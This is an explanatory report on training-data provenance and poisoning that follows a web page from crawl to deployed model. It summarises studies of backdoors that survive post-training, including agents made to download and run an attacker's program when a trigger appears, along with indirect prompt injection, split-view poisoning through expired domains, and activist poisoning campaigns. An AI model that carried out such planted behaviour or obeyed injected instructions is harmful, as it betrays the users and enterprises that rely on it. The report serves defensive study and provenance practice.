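# Provenance and verification of AI training data, and who is responsible for model security

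## How training data reaches a model and who handles it

The provenance of AI training data is the record of where the data came from, who handled it and how they changed it. Verification means checking that record, and checking that the finished model is what its maker says it is. Both matter for security because a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar assistants) gets its behaviour from text rather than programmed rules, and strangers wrote most of that text. Anyone who wants to change how the model behaves can try to place text where its developers will collect it. Several organisations handle the text before the model goes into use. The business that relies on the model has usually seen none of it, and people disagree about how much responsibility that business should have for the model's security.

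The organisations that collect data, train a model, deploy it and build applications on it are often different, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Six kinds of party matter most.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Page owner | Its own pages, and visits from crawlers that identify themselves | The text, who may comment on it, which crawlers it asks to stay away |
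| Crawler operator | Every page it fetches | Which addresses it visits, how often, what it keeps |
| Data supplier (collects, labels, hosts or sells data that others train on) | The datasets it handles | Selection, cleaning, labels, the files themselves |
| Developer (trains a model and releases it or sells access to it) | The corpus, the training process, the model's internals | Everything from filtering to release |
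| Hosting platform | The files it stores, or the requests to models it runs | The files it serves, and who gets access |
| Enterprise (a business or public body that deploys someone else's model) | Inputs and outputs, sometimes the model's internals, rarely the corpus | Its own further training, its instructions to the model, the documents and tools within the model's reach |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. OpenAI runs crawlers, trains models and hosts them.

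### From web page to corpus

Suppose the owner of a small cooking blog publishes a recipe with a comment box underneath. The first outside copy of the page will probably come from a crawler, a program that automatically follows links across the web and saves what it finds. The best-known crawler operator is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that also supplies data by giving its archive away. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages collected from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks. The full archive has more than 300 billion pages, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), but it leaves out anything behind a login, including a lot of social media.

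A corpus is the whole body of data on which a developer trains a model, and most open corpora begin with this archive. In *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, Paris (2026) lists nine public corpora that derive from it and adds that the web portions of the training data for the GPT and Llama models rest on it too. Filtering can only remove pages from the crawl, and no later step can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

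Like any site owner, the blog's owner can use a file named robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to keep out. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for separate purposes, so an owner can refuse GPTBot, which gathers training text, and still admit OAI-SearchBot, which is used for search results. Refusing a crawler doesn't remove copies it has already saved.

Website owners don't necessarily write all the text on their pages. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comment systems on 3.4% of them. In their analysis, site owners determine whether outsiders can add text to a page, developers and data suppliers such as Common Crawl determine what the crawler captures, and developers determine what remains after cleaning. Commenters have no direct control over any of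 these decisions.

A saved web page is mostly code, menus and layout, so somebody has to extract the plain text. Common Crawl publishes its own extraction, and its compressed text files for August 2026 are about 7% of the size of the raw ones. Many developers go back to the raw pages and extract the text themselves. The choice of tool affects whose text is kept. Graf and colleagues replaced real comments in saved copies of pages with test comments, and 71.9% of the test comments survived extraction. Text in automated advertising, which outsiders also supply, did not appear in the extracted text.

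The next step is filtering, which removes most of the web documents. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how this was done for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation that publishes its training data. The process started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl. Rules about length, language, repetition and spam cut that to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion.

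The Olmo team found exact copies by comparing hashes, which are short codes that a program computes from a file's contents. Identical files always give the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one, so a computer can match billions of documents without comparing them word by word. Two thirds of the documents that reached this step were redundant copies.

Hashes also have a security use. *Think Twice* (2026) records that the developer of the Metis-1.6 models split its training data into 806 files and hashed them. Anyone who holds those hashes can detect a later change to the files. Data that has not changed since a stated time is said to have integrity. Hashes can't reveal a malicious comment that was already in a file when the developer hashed it, because the hash will still match.

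The organisation that filters the data may not be the one that trains on it. NVIDIA, the chip maker, releases large pretraining datasets that supply about 70% of the corpus behind the model Motif 3, according to its developer's paper, *Motif 3* (2026). The developer filtered some of this data again, but NVIDIA had already chosen what to include. NVIDIA drew partly on Common Crawl's archive, which depends on what Common Crawl's crawler visited. A recipe that takes this route passes through Common Crawl, NVIDIA and the model's developer before training starts, and the blog's owner may have heard of none of them.

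Developers measure the result in tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or a piece of one. A model might handle "unsalted" as "un" followed by "salted". The mix on which the Olmo team pretrained its models contains 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. A person who read one document a minute, day and night, would need more than 7,300 years to finish. Wikipedia, the part that volunteers watch most closely, and its sister project Wikibooks together make up 0.04% of the tokens. Larger open collections exist, including one of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages (Oepen, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026).

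### From corpus to working model

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For example, a formula might estimate the price of a house as a fixed sum plus an amount per square metre. These two numbers are the formula's parameters, and an estate agent could find them by fitting the formula to past sales. Training similarly fits a model's parameters to data. The larger Olmo 3 models have 32 billion parameters.

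Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. It does this by lowering the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The value of −log *p* is close to 0 when *p* is close to 1, and about 4.6 when *p* = 0.01. Each document, such as a web page with a recipe, changes a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and the next document changes them again. The model can sometimes repeat a passage word for word afterwards, but its parameters contain no index of which document changed which parameter.

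A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant or an agent (a system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser). The developer trains the model on sample answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks where software rewards a correct result. These datasets are far smaller than the pretraining corpus and more carefully chosen, but outsiders still supply some of the data. NIST notes that developers may deliberately gather it from large numbers of people. Other models also generate some of it. The Olmo team trained on worked reasoning from models by Google and other developers even before post-training began.

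The developer then releases the model, and the form of release determines what an enterprise can inspect. With a hosted model, the parameters stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs, and the enterprise sends text in and gets text back. With an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that open weights do not mean open data. An enterprise running Qwen 3 on its own machines still cannot look up what Alibaba trained it on. Only a few projects, such as Olmo, also release the data and training code.

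Developers usually distribute open-weight models through a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, which stores models and datasets for others to download. The platform, or an intruder on it, could swap one file for another. An enterprise can guard against this by computing the hash of its download and comparing it with one the developer published elsewhere.

Suppose a supermarket chain now wants an assistant that suggests recipes. It takes a finished model and may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Enterprises usually do the fine-tuning, though developers use the same word for some of their own post-training. The chain might use old conversations between its staff and its customers. It knows this data far better than the developer knows the web and can change all of it, but customers wrote half of it. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters again, which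 can affect more than the task the chain had in mind.

The chain will probably also let the assistant fetch documents while it works, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as drawing on other sources, such as web search results or a company database, at the moment of use. Suppose a customer asks what to do with a glut of courgettes, and the assistant searches the web and finds the recipe page from the cooking blog. The model has already been trained on that page and now receives it again as a search result.

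Page owners have less control over the second route, in which a separate OpenAI program, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when a user's request calls for it. In December 2025, OpenAI removed the statement that this program would follow robots.txt, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. ChatGPT may still read a blog page for a user even if the blog's owner has blocked the training crawler.

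### Poisoned data and malicious input

Poisoned data is training data that someone deliberately added or altered to change how a model behaves. The change can be a general bias, such as a preference for one brand over its rival. It can also be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code except when a request contains a certain rare phrase, the trigger, which makes it add a security flaw. Ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the flaw, since testers have no reason to type the phrase.

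Malicious text that a model reads while working is a different problem, because it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Suppose that a comment under the recipe contains an instruction addressed to AI systems, and that the supermarket's assistant fetches the page and follows it. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. It works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel, with nothing to mark the comment as data. Once the chain blocks the page, the next customer gets a normal answer, unless the application has saved the text in a memory that the model reads later. Blocking the page doesn't undo what the assistant has already done, such as sending an email on the comment's instructions.

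Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, say that "poisoning" is insufficient as a term on its own because people apply it to pretraining data, the document collections that a model searches, its stored memory and even monitoring logs. NIST separates these cases by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls training data can insert or modify training samples, while one who controls resources can modify documents or web pages that the model will take in at run time.

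The same text can be both training data and input to a deployed model. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners post for language models to read, from its July 2026 crawl and found prompt injections in a few of them. Whoever wrote the injections was presumably targeting deployed models, but the files are now in an archive that developers use to build training corpora. Users' messages to a chatbot can also become training data. Microsoft's Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, so what users typed to it became training data almost at once. Because of this, Microsoft took Tay down within 24 hours of its launch in 2016.

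Poisoned training data is much harder to undo. A developer first has to notice the problem and find which of billions of documents caused it. Deleting those documents from the corpus doesn't change the model, because they have already influenced its parameters. NIST describes two ways of removing the influence of particular records. Exact methods retrain the model, either from scratch or from a saved copy that predates the unwanted data. Approximate methods adjust the existing parameters, which costs less but gives weaker guarantees. Graf and colleagues warn that if the data entered during pretraining, the developer may have to restart training from the beginning.

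Retraining from scratch is expensive even for a mid-sized model. Ettinger and colleagues report that the first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips and cost roughly $2.75 million. Pretraining and the stages directly after it took about 47 of those days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

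An enterprise that accidentally poisoned a model through its own fine-tuning data can recover more easily, by discarding the result and going back to the model it started from. If the poisoning happened during pretraining, that starting model has the fault too. The supermarket chain has neither the corpus nor the machines to retrain it, so it has to wait for the developer to repair it or switch to another model. When a developer publishes a repaired open-weight model, copies that others have already downloaded keep the fault until their owners replace them.

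## What counts as malicious training data, and how little of it changes a model

Malicious training data is data that someone places or alters to change a model's behaviour against the wishes of the people who train it or rely on it. The definition requires a lack of consent because developers routinely add data to change how a model behaves, and post-training consists almost entirely of this. It covers people who rely on the model because a developer could plant a backdoor in its own model and deceive the enterprises that download it.

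People often confuse malicious training data with three other kinds of problem data. The first is material that is illegal to hold or copy, such as images of child abuse or pirated books, which a developer has to remove even if it has no effect on the model. The second is hazardous knowledge. An accurate account of how to grow a dangerous pathogen may be lawful and sincere, but it is a problem because a model can learn it. The third is honest error, such as a recipe that gives too short a boiling time for kidney beans because the blogger misread her notes.

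These problems need different remedies. Checking who wrote a page may help against poisoning, but hazardous knowledge often comes from reputable scientists. A fact-checker could catch the false claim about kidney beans, but not a document that merely pairs a rare phrase with strange output, because nothing in it is false. The categories can also overlap, since a page written to make models help with weapons is both poisoned and hazardous.

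### Intent, effect or visibility

The definition depends on someone's purpose, which is hard to establish. One could instead judge a document by its effect on the model or by whether its author hid something. The three tests give different results for four examples.

| Example | Did someone mean to change a model? | Does it make a model worse? | Could a reader of the page tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
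| A government runs news sites that almost nobody visits, written for crawlers | Yes | Yes, if models repeat false claims | The claims are in plain view, the purpose isn't |
| Activists corrupt pages to harm AI | Yes, and some announce it | That is the aim | Not if the text is hidden from human visitors |
| A firm seeds praise of its own product across the web | Perhaps, or it may only want customers | It skews recommendations, even if every claim is true | It looks like ordinary enthusiasm |
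| A pharmacist's sincere page gives a wrong drug dose | No | Yes, possibly with serious results | Only a reader who knows the right dose |

Defining "malicious" by intent fits the word's ordinary meaning, but intent needs separating from motive. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, quotes a definition from the software company Oracle that covers manipulating AI systems through their training data or weaknesses in their design. As he points out, the definition doesn't mention motives, which need not be criminal. Activists may sincerely believe that they are protecting the public, and that affects how much to blame them, but their text still counts as poisoned because they mean to change how a model behaves without its developer's agreement.

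The government's sites are harder to classify. Propaganda counts as poisoned data when its target is a model, not when a crawler happens to pick up text written for people. Graf and colleagues explain that both kinds of campaign depend on spreading content widely, but one aimed at crawlers may use different sites and different text. They add that speakers of smaller languages are probably more exposed, since a campaign can more easily make up a large part of everything written in such a language. Most governments would presumably be glad to reach both audiences with one article, in which case the text won't show which one they had in mind.

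The firm is a milder case of the same difficulty. A press release is advertising, but a thousand invented customer reviews on pages that no customer reads look much more like an attempt to get into models' training data, even though each review could pass as real.

Judging data by its effect catches data that is harmful only in the wrong amount. It works badly as a definition, though, because nobody knows what a document will do until after training, and a failed attack would not count as an attack. Visibility is the easiest of the three for a filter to use, but plenty of hidden text on web pages is innocent, such as image descriptions for blind readers, and some of the most effective poisoned documents in experiments look like ordinary technical writing.

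It makes sense to call data malicious based on its purpose, but to decide whether to remove it based on the harm it is expected to cause. A developer who finds the wrong dose should delete it without first working out why it is there. Purpose matters afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to search for more data from the same source, warn other developers or go to court.

### The argument that the corpus is too large

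A common objection is that a few bad documents can't matter among billions. People who make it argue that an attacker's documents are a tiny share of the corpus, that their influence shrinks with their share, that later training removes whatever influence remains, and that testing would reveal anything left over.

The claim about share is true. In the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, 250 documents would be about one in 15 million.

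*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported the largest test up to that time of whether poisoned documents lose influence as their share of the training data shrinks. The study was a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The usual amount of training data was about 20 tokens per parameter, or some 260 billion tokens for the largest models, but some of the smaller models got half or double the usual amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and trained every combination three times.

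The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average of −log *p* over the tokens of a text, where *p* is the probability assigned to each token. A perplexity of 100 means the tokens were about as hard to predict as a pick from 100 equally likely ones. The researchers sampled continuations of 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

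With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about as well on the largest model even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training, after roughly the same number of poisoned documents.

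Dilution probably fails because the trigger occurs only in the poisoned documents, so very little in the remaining 260 billion tokens pushes the model's behaviour after the trigger back towards normal. Training on a recipe, for example, changes which words the model predicts in recipes but hardly affects what it does after the trigger. Ordinary text does have some effect. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean data alone.

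These results have limits. Producing gibberish is a low-stakes behaviour, and Anthropic says in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. The training runs were also short by current standards. The main experiment used 20 tokens per parameter and its variations used at most 40, while the Olmo 3 mix has about 185 for each parameter of the 32-billion-parameter models. Souly and colleagues also did not post-train their pretrained models, so they could not tell whether the backdoor would reach a finished assistant.

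### What survives post-training

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then turned the models into chatbots with clean post-training. They tested four attacks in separate models. Three used a trigger: one made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat its own prompt (which may contain a company's private instructions), and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favor one product over a rival, or get a simple fact wrong, for anyone who asked.

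Three of the four attacks persisted through post-training. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts and persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. The attack on the model's refusals did not measurably persist. This is only limited reassurance, because the trigger still changed the output, often into incoherent text, and Zhang and colleagues suspected that their models weren't capable enough to learn the intended behaviour.

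By 2026 developers were selling models as agents that run commands on a user's computer, where a backdoor can do more than corrupt the model's replies. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained such agents from scratch, pretraining models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on a 100-billion-token web corpus in which 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned. Post-training used only clean data and ended with training on command-line tasks. The backdoor was designed to make the agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

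The researchers compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was an ordinary string that appears naturally in the target organisation's requests, so the attacker has nothing more to do after the model's release. They sampled 32 attempts for each of about 1,000 test requests. The table gives results from the end of post-training, averaged over three training runs.

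| Model size | Ordinary trigger, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, any of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of 92.7% is the share of requests for which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. A user who made one such request of the 4-billion-parameter agent would have encountered the malicious command about half the time, but less than one time in fifty with the rare trigger. Hu and colleagues defend the 32-attempt measure by arguing that a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for an enterprise asking whether it will ever suffer an attack. The single-attempt figure is more useful for estimating how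 likely a quick test is to expose the backdoor.

The two figures also show that the backdoor worked much better on some requests than others. If every attempt had the same independent chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be 1 − (1 − *q*)³². For the rare trigger, *q* = 1.8% gives about 44%, far above the measured 10.5%. Some requests must therefore have set off the command repeatedly, while about nine in ten never did in 32 attempts. A tester could easily choose twenty requests that never set it off and conclude that the agent was safe.

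Some caution is needed with these numbers. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger, results ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The table shows the more effective of two styles of poisoned document, and the other reached only 3.2% and 0.0% on the 4-billion-parameter model. An attempt counted as a success if the agent wrote the command, even if the command would not have run, though a second model judged more than 90% of a sample of the commands workable.

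In this experiment, an enterprise choosing between the models on ordinary test scores would have had no reason to avoid a poisoned one. On five standard tests of general ability, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%. After post-training, the two were about equally good at command-line tasks. On requests without a trigger, the finished agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

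Only one of the four claims in the argument from size, the one about share, holds generally. Post-training removes only some planted behaviour. Tests designed to find backdoors may do better than ordinary ones.

### Count or share

If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus, a bigger corpus doesn't protect the developer, and the filters have to remove nearly every poisoned document. If 25,000 poisoned documents reach the filters and 99% are removed, 250 remain, which would have been enough in the gibberish experiment.

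Most of the direct evidence on backdoors suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack success rate. They saw the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. *SilentCall* (2026), a study of agents that secretly misuse their tools, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor (success in at least 90% of tests), even where those examples made up 49% of the data. Working backdoors became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The amount of clean data varied only about fourfold in that study, so it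 covers a much narrower range than the Llama experiment.

The figure of 250 doesn't carry over from one behaviour to another, though. Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents, and the finished agents never produced the malicious command, at any size or with either trigger. Length may be part of the reason. Their documents averaged about 200 tokens, against 1,680 in the gibberish study, so 250 of them held only about 50,000 tokens. But length can't be the whole explanation, because 2,500 of these documents held slightly more text than the 250 that produced gibberish, and agents trained on them succeeded on at most 1.4% of requests, with 32 attempts at each. Teaching a model to run an attacker's command in many different situations is evidently harder than teaching it to produce gibberish.

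The same experiments are too noisy to separate the effect of the number of trigger documents from the effect of their share of the corpus. Hu and colleagues put 50,000 documents with the rare trigger into corpora of 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens, using a larger model each time. The agents reached 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%. Neither the constant number nor the falling share predicts that pattern, and each figure comes from a single training run.

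Which documents the attacker uses can matter as much as how many. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) ran three fine-tuning experiments in which they changed only the choice of poisoned examples, keeping their number, the model and the clean data fixed. Attack success ranged from 3% to 80%. Most studies pick their examples at random, so if an attack fails with a given number of documents, a developer can't infer that the same number would be too few for an attacker who chooses carefully.

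For other kinds of damage, the poisoned share of the data does seem to matter. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how corrupted text lowers a model's general quality without a trigger. If ε is the poisoned share of the tokens, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text is roughly *C*ε*ᵃ*, where *C* and *a* change during training. This dependence on share makes sense if every corrupted passage has to compete with good text on the same subjects. A planted preference for a brand competes with everything else the corpus contains about that brand, so its effect may depend on the attacker's share of that material. The success of Phantom Transfer, an attack through fine-tuning data, also depends on the poisoned share.

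The share of poisoned examples can also affect concealment. In *SilentCall*, clean examples kept the hidden behaviour tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the behaviour was no longer hidden, so an attacker who adds too many is easier to catch.

The evidence suggests that developers should assess the risk of backdoors by the number of malicious documents, and the risk of general degradation by their share of the training data. It doesn't support any particular number of documents as a safe limit.

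### Whether larger models are more exposed

Early evidence suggested that larger models are easier to poison. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes fine-tuning models of 770 million to 11 billion parameters on data that included 100 poisoned examples. The 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's intended errors as the smallest model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that larger models learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster on average. Google's Gemma 2 was probably an exception, as its larger versions were less susceptible.

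Later pretraining studies had mixed results on how model size affects vulnerability. Zhang and colleagues found larger models more vulnerable to the attack that made them repeat their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Souly and colleagues found almost no difference between model sizes. In the agent experiments, attack success rose steeply with model size. In contrast, Graf and colleagues found that a brand preference planted through web comments faded after post-training, and faded more in larger models.

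The results differ partly because the teams held different things constant. In their main experiment, Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same corpus. Souly and colleagues gave larger models more clean data, as developers do in practice. A larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, while the extra clean data slightly weakens the poison's effect, so the two changes could roughly cancel out. Souly and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

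The planted behaviour differs too. Clean post-training contains little that contradicts an association with a trigger, but it might well affect how a model compares two car makers. None of the pretraining experiments went beyond 13 billion parameters, and the agent study stopped at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as theirs, but they are extrapolating across several orders of magnitude. The results do undermine the assumption that a large model is safe from backdoors because of its size.

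### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Researchers in these studies added the poisoned documents directly to the corpus. A real attacker has to get them there, and Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle and that knowing how few documents are needed therefore helps defenders more than attackers. It also points out that the attacker has to act first. A developer can inspect the data and the trained model afterwards, if it knows there is something to look for.

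Some people are openly trying to poison AI models. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes a project that gives website owners faulty code for AI crawlers to collect. Its organisers regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and wrote on their website that "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". One of them told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the project's members work for major US AI companies. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group devoted to poisoning started in the same month, January 2026, and had 46,000 followers by August. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* treats the movement as both a protest and a security concern.

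These activists mostly want to make models worse in general, and that kind of damage depends on the share of training data that is poisoned. Just 0.1% of the Olmo 3 mix would be almost 6 billion tokens, all of which would have to get through the developer's filters. An attacker who wants to plant one backdoor unnoticed probably has an easier task. Landymore thought it was too early to say whether many sites would join Poison Fountain or whether developers would simply filter out its material.

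The movement's best-known success came in June 2026, when DuckDuckGo's AI-generated search answers included the claim that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) attributes this partly to the AI's poor handling of several sources and partly to a coordinated campaign by members of the Reddit group. According to Schurter (2026), in *Suchmaschinen-KI behauptet, Trump sei an Tollwut gestorben*, the members wanted to draw attention to problems with AI.

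Judged by intent, this was certainly an attack, but it may not have been an attack on training data. DuckDuckGo's tool answers questions using search results and other companies' models. The false story could have come entirely from pages the tool found when it was asked, and neither account shows that any model had trained on the posts. Microsoft's Tay is a clearer case of public poisoning because it learned from what users typed, but it was a very different system from a model pretrained on a filtered web corpus.

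State propaganda raises the same problem of evidence, because a chatbot that repeats a planted claim may have learned it in training or read it in a search result. An enterprise can switch off the search tool and repeat the question several times in different words. If the chatbot keeps repeating the claim, it probably learned it in training, but this doesn't show that anyone planted it on purpose. Showing that requires finding the documents and working out where they came from, and with most models only the developer has the training corpus to search.

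## Provenance: what a record of origin shows and what it leaves open

Someone who finds a suspicious document in a corpus will want to know where it came from and what else arrived by the same route. A provenance record can show both, if anyone kept one. *PROV-DM*, a standard from the web standards body W3C, defines provenance as information about the entities, activities and people involved in producing a piece of data. Someone still has to use that information to judge how far to trust the data.

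Suppose the supermarket chain buys 10,000 recipes to fine-tune its assistant. The provenance record might show that a data supplier copied them from 40 cooking sites in March and removed the adverts. The chain may also care about four other properties. The dataset has integrity if nobody has changed it since the supplier hashed it. It is authentic if it came from that supplier and not from someone using the supplier's name. Its quality depends on whether the recipes work, and the chain has permission if it may lawfully use them. A dataset can have some of these properties without the others. For example, the chain may have no right to use a pirated cookbook even if it is authentic, unaltered and full of good recipes.

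A useful record for a single recipe would have at least these fields.

| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The full web address of the page | Finding other documents from the same place |
| Time of capture | 14 March 2026, 09:12 | Working out which version of the page it was, and who controlled the site then |
| Hash | A fingerprint of the saved page | Detecting later changes |
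| Transformations | Text extracted, adverts removed, ounces converted to grams | Finding the step that introduced a fault |
| Custodians | Crawler operator, data supplier, supermarket chain | Knowing whom to ask, and where someone could have swapped the file |
| Licence | The terms on the day of capture | Deciding whether the chain may use it |

Converting a dataset's measurements from ounces to grams changes the file, so the old hash no longer matches. The record needs a new hash after every transformation, or nobody can check the later versions.

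### When the page behind an address changes

The time of capture matters because the content at a web address can change. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied image datasets that consist of web addresses and captions. The compilers of these datasets don't distribute the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants to train on the pictures has to download them, sometimes years after the compiler looked at them.

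Website owners rent their domain names, and when an owner stops paying, someone else can take the name over. The new owner can then serve different pictures at the old addresses while the captions stay the same. Carlini and colleagues called this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the dataset and someone who downloads it later see different data.

In each of ten datasets examined in 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have gained control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images by buying expired domains. For two datasets with hundreds of millions of images each, control of 0.01% would have cost $60. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that together cost less than $1,000.

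The researchers bought some of the expired domains and logged the requests, without serving any images. They counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of a 400-million-image dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the targeted pictures 60% of the time. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none. The one domain that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing adverts.

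Published hashes stop split-view poisoning. The compiler hashes each picture when first saving it and adds the hash to the list. The user's download tool hashes each picture it receives and discards any that don't match. In practice, an attacker can't make a different picture with the same hash.

A strict hash check also rejects images that website owners have resized, cropped or recompressed for good reasons. Carlini and colleagues had the original files from a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images. By 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded 62% of the surviving images, even though the researchers had found no attack in the dataset. They considered perceptual hashes, which stay nearly the same when a picture is resized, but an attacker can alter a picture without changing its perceptual hash.

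Six of the ten datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. The researchers also added an optional check to the most popular download tool, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests they logged. Publishing hashes isn't enough if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but most of the tools people used to download them ignored the hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the study had no image hashes.

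Text corpora are mostly safe from this problem because Common Crawl saves the pages themselves, so a new owner of the cooking blog can't change the archived copy. But an attacker can still alter a page just before it is saved. Wikipedia's volunteers remove most vandalism quickly, but developers usually train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot keeps whatever was on the page when it was taken. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of the English articles in a snapshot, if Wikipedia's limits on editing didn't stop them. They also estimated that editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. They proposed holding each snapshot back for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before release, but most of the web has no such editors.

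### Documentation schemes

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018. In a datasheet, a dataset's makers answer set questions in prose, including why they built it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and who maintains it. The answers help people decide whether to use the dataset, but software can't easily check them. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of outside researchers, tries to reconstruct the sources, creators and licences of datasets whose makers left little documentation.

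Companies that trade data want something more uniform. Nineteen members of the Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of large businesses, wrote provenance standards that came out in July 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Pfizer and Walmart were among them. The standards have eight categories of metadata. Bobbit, in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, says they are meant to show who is responsible for data, what has happened to it and how people are using it. OASIS, a standards organisation, has since taken over the work, and its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC’s Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) opened a draft to public review until June 2026. The scheme would suit the supermarket's purchase of recipes. It is harder to apply to a web crawl, because nobody can fill in the metadata for each of several billion pages.

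A bill of materials is a list of a product's components. Software companies use them so that, when someone finds a flaw in a component, customers can check whether their software contains that component. A bill of materials for AI adds models and datasets to the list. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are machine-readable and began as formats for ordinary software. SPDX now has a separate group of fields for datasets, including how their makers collected and processed the data. CycloneDX lets a publisher attach datasets to the description of the model trained on them.

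Formats provide places to put information, but they don't settle how much a publisher should disclose. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the cyber agencies of seven large economies, published a minimum list in May 2026. It has ten fields for each dataset:

- name, description, content and identifier
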